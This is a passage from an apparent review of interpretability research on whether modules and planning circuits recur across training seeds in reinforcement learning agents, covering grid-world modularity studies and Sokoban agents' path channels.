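The neurons in the first agent were left over from training and had almost no effect on its reward, whereas the second agent depended completely on its own. Another agent earned 21.1 with no active neurons in the two layers examined, because its biases alone made it move up. These agents had no connection penalty, and active neurons are not modules, so the result doesn't imply that the grid modules differ in this way. It does show that two seeds can look similar in structure and return but fail the intervention test.

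If the trained networks were available, testing the connections in the grid by calculating the ARI on inputs and actions would take almost no computation. The test would show whether the agents without diagrams have the same structure and how often an action is disconnected in Go to Key.

### How much ten seeds can establish

Suppose a fraction $p$ of all seeds would produce the two modules. The probability that $n$ independent runs all produce them is $p^n$. The lowest $p$ that is still compatible with this outcome, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%, solves $p^n = 0.05$:

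$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all with the modules | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The ten runs in the first version are therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and three matching diagrams in one environment are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. Pooling the six diagrams from the two obstacle tasks raises the bound to 61%, but this assumes the rate is the same in both tasks. These are lower limits, not best estimates. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after ten successes in ten runs, the next run would have an 11 in 12 chance (92%) of succeeding.

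Agreement between two new runs is harder to guarantee, because both have to produce the modules. If 74% of runs produce them, both runs will do so in 55% of pairs. If all the other runs shared one alternative structure, another 7% of pairs would match, bringing the total to about 62%. A result of ten out of ten is therefore consistent with more than a third of pairs disagreeing.

A small sample can also miss a second structure. If one seed in five produced a different division, three runs would miss it 51% of the time and ten runs 11% of the time. The three matching diagrams in each obstacle task are therefore weak evidence that no other structure exists there. In Go to Key, the three diagrams show two structures, so one appeared twice and the other once. The lower bound for the structure that appeared twice is only 14%, so three diagrams are too few to establish which is more common.

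The calculation for ten runs also assumes that the researchers fixed the penalty strength before looking at the results. Instead, they identified 0.0014 afterward as the point above which all ten seeds had modules. If the true rate at some strength were 80%, ten out of ten would still occur 11% of the time, and searching many strengths would give several chances of finding such a result. Luck is less likely because all ten seeds also had modules at higher strengths, but if the same seeds were used throughout, those results are not fully independent evidence. Testing new seeds at one preselected strength would avoid both problems.

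### Later studies

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or direct extension of the grid study. Several later studies used more seeds or related methods, but none tested whether the same modules recur.

Evidence from outside reinforcement learning also supports the rise in modularity under a distance penalty. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), the average modularity over 20 seeds rose steadily with stronger regularisation in networks with a distance cost. In networks without this cost, modularity seemed to peak at weaker regularisation. This agrees with the grid results on the degree of modularity, but an average score does not show whether the 20 networks had the same modules.

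Shi and colleagues also calculated CKA in their study of arithmetic rules, which used 30 runs per condition, but they compared layers within the same network. Their scores measure how much a representation changes from layer to layer. A test of recurrence would use CKA to compare matching parts of different runs.

*Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam, 2026) is the closest later work in reinforcement learning. They studied spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, and used 20 seeds per condition. Before training, they assigned every neuron to a community. One community receives the observation, each action has its own, and the remaining "latent" communities carry internal state. Unlike Louvain, their learning rule keeps the partition fixed and changes the weights until activity mostly stays within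 the communities.

The rule does this by shortening the description of how activity moves through the network. A code can use short names for neurons within a community, but needs extra bits whenever activity crosses to another one. For example, with four equally active neurons in two communities of two, the description needs about 1.58 bits per step if activity crosses between communities once every ten steps on average, and 2.88 bits if it crosses every second step. The rule therefore weakens connections that carry activity out of a community and strengthens those that keep it inside.

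On the pole-balancing task CartPole, this rule raised the mean return over training by 65 to 87 points, depending on the neuron model. Ramavarapu and colleagues also compared diagrams of trained non-spiking networks, with one seed per training condition. The communities were clearer in networks trained with the rule than in those that only started with sparse links between communities.

The researchers chose the communities in advance, so finding the same action communities in every run would not be evidence that training rediscovers them. The latent communities would make a better test because they have no assigned task. One might track the pole's angle in one run and its speed in another. Comparing them across the 20 seeds could establish whether they develop the same roles.

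Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, also designed the modules by hand. The agents learned with PPO to navigate around predators, and a learned mechanism set how much control each module had. Over six seeds, the entropy of this allocation fell to 0.046 ± 0.024, where zero means one module has all the control. But entropy doesn't depend on which module is in control. It would be zero whether a run always relied on its memory module or always on its heading module, so different modules could dominate in different runs even if entropy were low in all of them.

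## Do the modules recur across environments?

Soligo and colleagues trained separate agents for three grid tasks and for Pong. Their results therefore concern whether training on a new task produces the same kind of division, not whether one trained agent can transfer to another task. They found one module for each axis of movement: two in each flat grid, three in the three-dimensional grid and one in Pong. However, the agents' inputs and actions already follow the same pattern before training, so the modules may simply reflect it.

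### Four tasks and their axes

| Environment | What the agent observes | Actions | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Obstacles | Relative positions of the goal and the balls | Left, right, up, down | 2 |
| Dynamic Obstacles in three dimensions | The same, with a third coordinate | The same, plus forward and backward | 3 |
| Go to Key | Relative positions of two keys, and which one is the target | Left, right, up, down | 2 |
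| Pong | Six numbers describing the paddles and the ball | Move either way along one axis, or stay | 1 |

Steering is simpler in these grids than in the public ones they are based on. The Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page documents the standard version, in which the agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward, and sees a 7×7 image of its surroundings. The agents in the table move directly in any direction and receive coordinates.

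The flat and three-dimensional obstacle tasks allow the closest comparison, because every input and action of the flat task also exists in the three-dimensional one. In both kinds of agent, one module contains horizontal distances and the actions "left" and "right", and another contains vertical distances and the actions "up" and "down". The third dimension adds a module without changing this division.

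This agreement is about connections and does not show whether the shared modules also work alike. A researcher could test that by giving the three-dimensional agent flat observations, in which the goal and every ball lie in the agent's own plane. Both agents would then face the same situations, and the researcher could compare how their horizontal modules respond and what silencing them does.

### The shared input in Go to Key

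Go to Key fits the pattern except that its two modules, which have separate actions, share the input that identifies the target key. The diagrams for this task also show two structures across seeds, as the previous section described.

Correlation alignment, the agreement between the partition from the weights and the one from the activations, is lower here too. The mean for Go to Key never exceeded 0.697 at any penalty strength, while the mean over all three grid tasks peaked at 0.834. Each task contributes ten agents to that overall mean, so at its peak the two obstacle tasks must have averaged at least

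$$\frac{3\times0.834-0.697}{2}\approx0.90$$

The shared input could explain the gap. Suppose a network has four hidden neurons, one for the horizontal and one for the vertical distance to each of two keys, and each neuron is active only when its key is the target. An active neuron takes the value 1 or 3 with equal probability, independently of the others, and an inactive neuron is 0. If each key is the target half the time, the two neurons for key 1 have a correlation of 0.67 because they switch on and off together. The two horizontal neurons have a correlation of −0.67 because one is always off when the other is on.

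Grouping by activation would therefore put the neurons together by key, whereas the weights group them by axis. The adjusted Rand index between these two partitions is −0.5, even though the network has a module for each axis. So a low alignment score in Go to Key could mean that activations reflect the target key as well as the axis, rather than that the agents steer less modularly. Nobody has shown that the trained agents contain such neurons, but silencing single neurons while switching the target key would reveal any that exist.

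### What one module in Pong adds

The unpruned Pong agent has 435 parameters, which matches a network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and three actions. This network is smaller than the grid agents but still has room for two pathways, so a lack of room does not explain why it has only one module.

On their project page, Soligo and colleagues describe an earlier Pong agent that learned to ignore the "stay" action, the ball's velocities and the horizontal position of its own paddle, but still relied on both coordinates of the opponent's paddle. This was a preliminary run with one seed, average scores between 3 and 6, and no pruning or fine-tuning, so some of the agent's connections may have been unnecessary.

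The reliance on the opponent could also be real. The opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's height roughly matches the ball's, and an agent could use either input, or both, to steer. Reliance on the opponent's horizontal position is harder to explain if that position stays constant during play, but a constant input can still act as an extra bias. Two Pong agents with the same single module could therefore connect to different inputs and play in much the same way.

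Pong has only one axis of movement and one group of related actions, so we cannot use it to determine why the number of modules follows the number of axes.

### What happens when a module is disabled

To test the roles that the diagrams suggest, Soligo and colleagues changed the parameters of one module at a time and ran the altered agents for 10,000 episodes. They used either saturation, which disables a module by setting its parameters to a large negative value, or negation, which reverses the sign of the parameters.

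Disabling a module greatly reduced movement along its axis. The last column below is based on the shares in the paper's tables because some percentages in its text differ slightly from them.

| Environment and moves counted | Share before | Share after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional grid: forward and backward | 36.1% | 6.3% | −83% |
| Flat grid: up and down | 51.0% | 2.4% | −95% |
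| Three-dimensional grid: left and right, after disabling community 2 | 42.6% | 22.9% | −46% |

In the last row, community 2 labels a module for a different axis, so left and right moves should have remained. With 10,000 episodes, random variation between episodes cannot explain changes this large.

The drop in left and right moves is larger than it looks. Because the shares add up to 100%, removing another axis should make left and right moves more common. Up and down moves must have made up the remaining 21.3% before the intervention. If the relative odds of the surviving actions had stayed the same, the share of left and right moves would have risen to 54% without up and down, or to 67% without forward and backward. The actual share was 22.9%.

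One explanation is that community 2 contains neurons that horizontal steering also uses, in which case the modules in this network are not fully independent. Another is that the agent ended up in different situations. An agent that can no longer steer along one axis may reach the goal's column, have no further reason to move sideways, and spend the rest of the episode dodging balls along the axis that still works. The share of left and right moves would then fall even though horizontal steering was intact.

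Comparing relative scores, as in the earlier protocol, would distinguish these explanations. If the score for "right" relative to "left" stayed the same on the same observations, the agent would have kept its horizontal steering but used it less. If the relative score changed, the two modules would overlap in function.

### Why a fall in moves is weak evidence

The clean cases have a different weakness. Each module includes the output neurons for its own actions, so setting those neurons' parameters to a large negative value can suppress the actions whatever the hidden neurons do. This follows from the arithmetic of the intervention and is not one of the paper's findings.

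An agent that ignores its observations and chooses each of four actions with a probability of 25% has no horizontal steering to lose. Yet if we set its biases for "left" and "right" to −20 and leave the other two scores at 0, the probability of each of those two actions falls to about one in a billion. The share of horizontal moves drops from 50% to practically zero, a bigger effect than any in the table. The 2.4% and 6.3% that remained in the real networks show that the suppression there was incomplete, but a large fall still establishes little more than that the module contains those actions, which the diagrams already showed.

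The agent's performance with its remaining actions is more informative. Soligo and colleagues report that disabling a module did not increase the failure rate along the other axes. With its left-right module disabled, the agent could still avoid obstacles by moving up and down. In the first version of the study, they tested modules by masking them and likewise assigned one module to each of the two axes.

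This result depends on the hidden neurons. In agent C, the invented agent whose three neurons each contribute to both kinds of steering, a target two squares right and two up gives "up" a score of 2. If we grouped the first neuron with the action "right" and disabled both, the score for "up" would fall to 0, so vertical steering would get worse. In agent A, which has one neuron for each axis, the score for "up" would not change. Intact vertical steering is therefore evidence that the vertical module does not need the hidden neurons in the horizontal one.

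The claim that those hidden neurons steer horizontally has to rest on the earlier argument from the module's connections and the agent's success. Disabling the neurons spared vertical steering, but disabling idle neurons would have done the same.

Collisions per step are a fairer measure of whether avoidance survived than collisions per episode, because an agent that can't reach the goal's column stays in the grid longer, which gives the balls more chances to hit it. At a collision risk of 0.1% per step, the risk is 2% over 20 steps but almost 10% over 100 steps.

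Masking raises another problem with action shares. If masking sets the horizontal module's output to zero, "left" and "right" always score 0. When the target is in the agent's own column and the vertical scores are 3 and −3, the agent rarely moves sideways. When the target is in its row and both vertical scores are −3, about 95% of its moves are horizontal, but it goes the wrong way as often as the right way. Because the agent can make many horizontal moves after losing all horizontal steering, a test of steering should measure whether its direction depends on the target.

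### What negation can show

In at least some networks, negating a module's weights changes the direction of the agent's moves more than it blocks them. The grid agents have three layers of weights. If the neurons use tanh and have no biases, reversing the sign of every weight in an isolated module reverses its output, because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$ and three sign changes are equivalent to one. The agent would then move left when the target is on the right. Its share of horizontal moves might hardly change, but it would get further from the target.

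Negation can have a different effect with ReLU neurons. In a chain of two hidden neurons with weights of 1, a distance of 2 gives both neurons an activation of 2 and produces a score of 2. With the weights negated, the same distance gives the first neuron an input of −2, so it and everything after it output 0. A distance of −2 activates the first neuron, but the second then receives −2 and outputs 0. The score is 0 in both cases, so negation has disabled the module rather than reversed it.

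A real reversal would be stronger evidence than a fall in action shares, because blocking an action cannot make an agent move away from its target. It would show that the signal reaching the actions contains the target's direction, but not where the network computes that signal, since reversing only the weights into the output neurons has the same effect.

A better intervention would directly change only hidden neurons, not output neurons. Suppose the target is above and to the right of the agent. The researcher records the horizontal module's hidden activations for a target above and to the left, then copies them into the network. If the agent then prefers left to right, and its preference for up over down is unchanged, the hidden neurons in that module determine horizontal direction. The same experiment on the vertical module would complete the double dissociation. Repeating both experiments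 in the flat and three-dimensional grids would test whether the modules recur in function as well as in connections.

### Do the modules copy the encoding?

Even perfect interventions would not explain why the modules divide by axis. The penalty already favours that division because the inputs and actions are separated by axis. A third dimension adds inputs, actions and a direction of travel all at once, so the change from two modules to three could be due to the encoding, the task or both.

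In the obstacle tasks, the agents' modules divided by axis even though avoiding balls requires both distances, and the agents lost some return. The modules there seem to reflect the encoding and the penalty more than the task's requirements.

A thought experiment makes the explanation easier to test. Leave the room and the four actions as they are, but turn the coordinates that the agent observes by 45 degrees. In place of the horizontal distance $d_x$ and the vertical distance $d_y$, it receives

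$$u=\frac{d_x+d_y}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{d_y-d_x}{\sqrt2}$$

No information is lost, since $d_x=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ and $d_y=(u+v)/\sqrt2$. But a neuron that tracks horizontal distance now needs two incoming weights of 0.71 instead of one weight of 1. Ignoring distance, this raises the logarithmic penalty from $\log 2\approx0.69$ to $2\log1.71\approx1.07$, a 54% increase.

A simpler policy exists. It scores "right" as $u$, "left" as $-u$, "up" as $v$ and "down" as $-v$. If the target is two squares right and one up, the agent moves right twice, after which "right" and "up" have equal scores. If it then goes up, it arrives. If it goes right, it overshoots, goes up, and has another even chance of arriving on the next move. The route can wind around the target, but Go to Key gives no reward for speed, so an agent that arrives this way still earns the full return.

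This agent would have two completely separate modules, one connected to "left" and "right" and the other to "up" and "down". In a diagram they would look like the original agents' modules, but neither would track horizontal or vertical distance. If agents trained with turned coordinates developed such modules, the division would come from the encoding. If they recovered $d_x$ and $d_y$ even though that is harder, the division would reflect something about the room or the actions. If the encoding explanation is right, turning the actions as well, so that the agent moves diagonally, would make the modules line up with the diagonals. The researcher would then have to place targets only on squares that diagonal moves can reach.

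### The range of the variables

One theory predicts that some networks would recover the original axes. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with nonnegative activations that keep the squares of their activations and weights small. For linear networks that reconstruct their inputs, they proved exactly when each neuron in the best solution responds to only one variable. Roughly, this happens when the variables' joint range is close to a rectangle, so that both can take extreme values at the same time.

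The reason lies in the bias that each neuron needs to keep its activation from going below zero. In a simplified case, where the variables are uncorrelated and centred on zero, a neuron that mixes two variables is cheaper than two separate neurons if

$$b_{\text{mixed}}^2 < b_1^2+b_2^2$$

On a four-by-four grid, $d_x$ and $d_y$ each range from −3 to 3. Separate neurons for the two distances each need a bias of 3, so their squared biases sum to 18. A single neuron that adds the distances needs a bias of 6, because the target can be three squares to the left and three squares down at once. Its squared bias is 36, twice the total for separate neurons.

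The turned coordinates reverse this result. Both $u$ and $v$ range from −4.24 to 4.24, but they cannot reach their extremes together, because their joint range in the square room is a diamond. Separate neurons for $u$ and $v$ now use an energy of 36, while a neuron that adds them needs a bias of 4.24 and uses 18. The sum equals $\sqrt2\,d_y$, where $d_y$ is the vertical distance. Since turning the coordinates does not change the energy of the weights in this theory, its best solution has neurons for horizontal and vertical distance whichever coordinates the network receives.

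On the turned grid, a connection penalty would therefore favour the given coordinates, while an energy penalty would favour the axes of the room. This prediction is tentative for policies, because the theorem covers linear networks and an agent changes the range of its observations by moving. Dorrell and colleagues did find the same trend in nonlinear networks, where removing the corners of the range produced much more mixing than other changes that made the variables equally dependent.

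A researcher could also keep the original coordinates and use only targets within three steps of the agent. This would remove the corners of the range, so a mixed neuron would incur an energy penalty of 9, compared with 18 for two separate neurons. If the range matters, agents trained with an energy penalty should begin to mix the axes, whereas the modules should stay the same if the encoding alone determines them.

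### Images and turning

An agent that sees the grid as an image receives no separate inputs for the two axes, but experiments outside reinforcement learning suggest that modules can still form. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on images with a single lit pixel to report two numbers from one to nine, one for the region containing the pixel and one for its place within that region. When all combinations of the two numbers were equally common, the hidden neurons specialised in one number or the other with the energy penalties but not without them.

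Shi and colleagues obtained a similar result when they replaced the inputs in their arithmetic task with pairs of images of handwritten digits. Across 30 runs, the parts they extracted for each rule did better on that rule than on the others. Specialised parts can therefore form without separate input features. However, both studies kept separate outputs and trained on correct answers, so the division could have come from the outputs.

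If the agent can only turn and move forward, the action "forward" changes the horizontal distance to the target when the agent faces right and the vertical distance when it faces up. Modules for the two axes would then have to share the "forward" output, so a search of the whole network might find one module even if the earlier layers process the axes separately. To check for this, the researcher would have to silence groups of hidden neurons and record whether the agent fails to reach the target's column, its row, or both.

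The choice of coordinates also matters. If they turn with the agent, one gives the distance ahead and the other the distance to the side. "Forward" then depends mostly on the distance ahead and turning on the distance to the side, which gives the network a new ready-made division. Coordinates fixed to the room avoid introducing this division.

The standard environment in the Farama Foundation's documentation combines image input with turning. It also restricts the agent's view, penalises collisions and gives more reward for reaching the goal sooner. Neither separate coordinates nor separate actions could explain axis modules that appeared there. If none appeared, any of these changes might be the reason. Two intermediate tasks would help identify the cause, one with images and direct moves, the other with fixed coordinates and turning. Finding axis modules only in the first task would suggest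 that they come from the actions, and finding them only in the second would suggest that they come from the inputs.

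## Recurring parts in agents trained without a modularity penalty

The connection cost in the grid study favours the same kind of division in every run, so it may explain much of the agreement between runs. Agents trained on reward alone have no such cost, so if the same parts appear in several of them, the cause must be the task, the architecture or the way the agents learn.

Three kinds of part can recur:

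- A concept recurs if researchers can read the same information from both networks' activations with a simple formula.
- A channel recurs if each network has an individual unit that carries this information.
- A module recurs if each network has a functional module with the same job.

The studies below analyse agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. They give strong evidence for recurring concepts, moderate evidence for recurring channels and very little for recurring modules. A concept can recur without a matching channel, because one network may store it in a single unit while another spreads it over ten. Channels can also recur without forming a module if they depend heavily on the rest of the network.

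### Sokoban and its recurrent network

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight floor with walls. It can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong move can make the level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 for each box it puts on a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off one, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also receives a small penalty for each step.

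The main network in these studies is a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each, and every channel stores one number for each square of the board. The network updates each channel by applying the same kernels, which are three-by-three grids of weights, at every square. It runs all three layers three times before each move and keeps their state for the next move. The name DRC(3,3) refers to the three layers and three repetitions. As with ordinary neurons, the order of the channels is arbitrary.

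Training includes no connection cost and penalises weight size only in the output layers. It is also model-free, so the agent receives neither a model of how boxes move nor a procedure for planning. Even so, when a DRC(3,3) agent has to wait six steps before its first move, it solves 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% without the wait, as we would expect if the network were using the extra computation to plan.

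### Reading and changing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in one DRC(3,3) agent. They defined two concepts for each square: the direction in which the next box will leave it, and the direction from which the agent will next enter it. Each concept's value is one of the four directions or "never".

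A linear probe reads each concept from the list $g$ of 32 channel values at a square. It computes a score $w_k\cdot g$ for each possible value $k$ of the concept and picks the highest. The probe has only 160 weights, so it can't do much computation of its own. It predicted both concepts far better than a probe on the raw observation did. Including the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores this information at the square it concerns.

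Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a sequence of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes that predicted the action one to ten steps ahead had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but were only slightly better than probes on the observation. The agent therefore seems to organise its plan by place rather than by time.

A probe can detect information that the agent doesn't use, so they changed the activations. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" at squares on the short route and its weights for the desired direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

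| Layer changed | Agent's route | With random weights | Box's route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates with random weights had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the box result in layer 1 is the least secure. The other results are good evidence that the agent acts on these concepts.

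These findings all concern a single training run. Bush and colleagues trained each probe with five seeds, but all five probes read the same agent. As with the robot-control autoencoders discussed earlier, the seeds test whether the analysis tool gives consistent results, not whether separately trained policies do.

### The same concept in a separate run

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and used similar probes. The two agents differed in more than their seeds.

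| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Seven symbols on an 8×8 board | Colour image of 10×10 pixels, including the outer wall |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2 billion |
| Test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Levels for interventions | 200 variants of handmade levels | Hard levels from a standard collection |

The second agent also represented the directions of future box pushes. A probe predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened, and changing the activations often changed which way the agent pushed a box. The same concept therefore recurred in two separately trained agents despite these differences, and both used it to act.

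This is a replication across training runs, but the two research groups were not fully independent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both studies, and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their probes' spatial structure and some of their concepts from Bush and colleagues. Sharing concepts made it easier to get the same result in both studies, but it can't explain why the interventions worked in both agents.

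The groups changed the activations differently. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights once, whatever the current score was. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ is the probe's weights for the desired direction. Suppose $h=(2,0)$ and $p=(1,2)$, so the score is 2. Adding $p$ to $h$ raises the score to 7, while the formula with $\alpha=12$ gives $h'=(4,4)$ and a score of 12. If another direction's score stays at 9, only the larger change makes the desired direction score higher. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

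On hard levels, the researchers' interventions on box directions succeeded 49.3% of the time. The researchers also report a "best-case" rate of 82.5%, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without obviously trapping the box. If the three attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1-(1-0.493)^3$, or 87%, so the higher rate is weak evidence for their explanation that many failures occurred because the agent avoided trapping a box.

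### Where the two agents seem to differ

The results for redirecting the agent's own path are harder to reconcile. Bush and colleagues redirected their agent in at least 90% of cases, while Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in 7.1%, or 20.7% in the best case.

The difference may come from the tests rather than the agents. In the handmade levels, the agent walked to another part of the board without having to push a box. On the hard levels, many of the tested moves were pushes, for which the box's path probably matters more. Bush and colleagues also changed several squares at once and repeated part of the change at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square. In a simple level with two equally good walking routes, Taufeeque and colleagues could steer their agent along either one. Running both tests on both agents would show whether the agents really differ.

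The groups also disagreed about search, meaning the comparison of several possible plans. Bush and colleagues saw plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several parts developing in parallel. Their agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that their agent did not search explicitly, because they found no sign that it assigned a value to each competing plan. A later, closer study of the same network brought their account nearer to Bush and colleagues' account.

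### Channels that carry paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took that closer look in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Their main analysis uses the network from the 2024 study, so the two studies count as one training run. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many of them store one direction of movement. For example, a "box right" channel is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

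They labelled 20 channels as box paths, 10 as agent paths and 29 as combinations of several directions. Another eight represent the agent's next action, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no clear meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others, the long-term channels, cover later ones. If one box has to move right through a square and another has to move down through it later, a long-term channel can store the second move.

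The kernels between these channels build the plan in four steps:

1. Kernels that read the observation activate short path segments next to boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels copy the activity to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it.
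4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The strength of the extension kernels limits the length of a path. In a simplified example, if each extension keeps 80% of the activity, about 11% remains after ten squares. With all the weights 20% larger, each extension keeps 96%, and 66% remains. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 had a similar effect in the real network, increasing the maximum size it could solve in a family of zigzag levels from 15×15 squares to 25×25.

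Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the channel labels. They erased the values a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current observation and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to random sets of 37 path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so group size explains only part of the difference.

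In another test, researchers changed channels to make the agent take a different action. Changing the box-path channels worked 86.3% of the time. Changing the four channels that pass the next action to the output layers worked 99.7% of the time, but like the grid interventions on output neurons, this reveals little about how the network chooses an action. The box-path result is stronger evidence about planning because the box-path channels act earlier.

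### Five training seeds

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated part of the channel analysis on four more DRC(3,3) agents, each trained with a different seed. An automatic method labelled a channel if its activity predicted a certain type of move with an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.95. For a "box right" channel, this means that, more than 95% of the time, activity is higher at a random square from which a box will move right than at a random other square.

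| Network | Box paths | Agent paths | Long-term | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Seed 2 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Seed 3 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Seed 4 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Seed 5 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

Every network also had three or four channels for the next action at the agent's square and three or four that spread this information over the whole board. The automatic method found only three of the four known channels of the first type in the main network, so finding only three channels is not good evidence that a network lacks one of the directions.

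The exact counts also need caution. The table lists 31 box-path channels in the main network, while the researchers had assigned 20 to this group by hand. Channels that combine directions may also pass the automatic threshold. Against the manual labels, the method had an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels. This score combines the share of real path channels the method found with the share of its labels that were correct.

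The kernels give better evidence that the networks work alike. In all five networks, averaged kernels extend box paths forward and backward in each of the four directions. The evidence for competition between directions is slightly less clear, because the usual pattern appears in "most networks" according to the study's text but in all of them according to a figure caption.

Averages can hide differences between individual channels. Even in the main network, most individual kernels for downward box paths differ from the ideal pattern, often because they are shifted or include an extra square. The study therefore shows that groups of channels with the same role recur, but not that each channel in one network has a close counterpart in another.

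A fair comparison of individual channels would have to try different shifts and signs as well as different orderings, because a channel can store a path one or two squares away from its true position and can use negative activity where another uses positive. Suppose two networks represent the same horizontal path of four squares on an 8×8 board, with ones on the path and zeros elsewhere, but one network stores it one row higher. The correlation between the two channels is −0.07, although they carry the same information. The baseline would have to allow for the same number of attempts as the comparison.

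All five networks have path channels, which is encouraging, but by the earlier calculation the true rate could still be as low as 55%. The interventions on activations also cover fewer runs than the channel labels do. For DRC(3,3), they come from the main network and from Bush and colleagues' agent. The evidence from the four additional networks consists of predictions and weights.

Delaying behaviour also recurred across seeds. The agent in the 2024 study sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, and its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained agents with an extra action for standing still, using three seeds for each of several penalties on that action. With a lower penalty, the agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. These agents seem to delay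 for extra computation in the same way, but this alone does not show that they have the same internal parts.

### Other networks and another game

Both groups also examined networks of other sizes and a ResNet, which has no memory from one move to the next. DRC(1,9) has one layer that runs nine times per move, and DRC(9,1) has nine layers that each run once.

| Network | Group | Evidence from probes | Interventions |
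|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | Both concepts present | Successful |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | Both concepts present in some later layers | Successful in some layers |
| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues | Box directions present, weaker over long distances | None reported |
| ResNet with 24 blocks | Bush and colleagues | Both concepts present | Successful in some layers |
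| ResNet with 9 blocks | Taufeeque and colleagues | Box directions present | None reported |

The main text of the 2024 study describes the plan in its ResNet as causal, but the appendix on that network reports only how well a probe predicts box movements. The causal evidence for ResNets therefore comes from Bush and colleagues.

The plan develops at a similar relative depth in the two ResNets. Probes for box directions improved until about the tenth block in the 24-block network and over the first four blocks in the 9-block network, a little over 40% of the way through each. The match is rough, since the networks also differ in the width and design of their blocks, but it suggests that separate runs may share a sequence of processing as well as a concept.

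In DRC(9,1), probes decode box directions slightly better in layer 8, but interventions to change the plan worked much better in layer 6. Two networks could therefore have the same concept in the same layer and still use it at different points.

Beyond Sokoban, Bush and colleagues report preliminary probe results for a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. They tested whether similar planning can arise in another game, but not whether the same channels would reappear there. Sokoban concepts about boxes also have no direct counterpart in Mini PacMan.

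### Do the path channels form modules?

The path channels have identifiable functions, but none of the three studies divided the whole network into modules or measured how isolated the groups of channels were. The published weights allow a rough estimate of this isolation for four possible modules, one for each direction of box movement.

In the main network, the average connection from a short-term box direction to itself reached a strength of about 0.5 during training. The average connection to a different direction reached about 0.2 and was inhibitory. Each direction inhibits the other three and receives inhibition from all three. If we ignore all other connections, its isolation is

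$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+6\times0.2}\approx0.29$$

If all connections were equally strong, isolation would be $1/7$, or about 0.14. Each direction is therefore more strongly connected to itself than to the others, but it is far less isolated than the modules in the strongly penalised grid agents, whose isolation is about 0.95. This estimate leaves out most of the network, so it can't show whether larger modules exist.

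The connections between directions are also necessary for choosing between equally good routes. In a level with two such routes, the network normally suppresses one. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels, both routes stayed active. A penalty that completely separated the directions would remove this way of choosing between routes.

The memory experiment doesn't establish a functional module either. Erasing the path channels had a larger effect than erasing the others, but the researchers measured only the ability to solve levels. A double dissociation would need a second ability that depends more on the other channels. To test the four directions, researchers could silence all the "box right" channels and check whether the network can still plan upward pushes, then do the reverse. Repeating this in all five networks would test whether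 the directions work as modules and whether those modules recur.

### What the task and the architecture contribute

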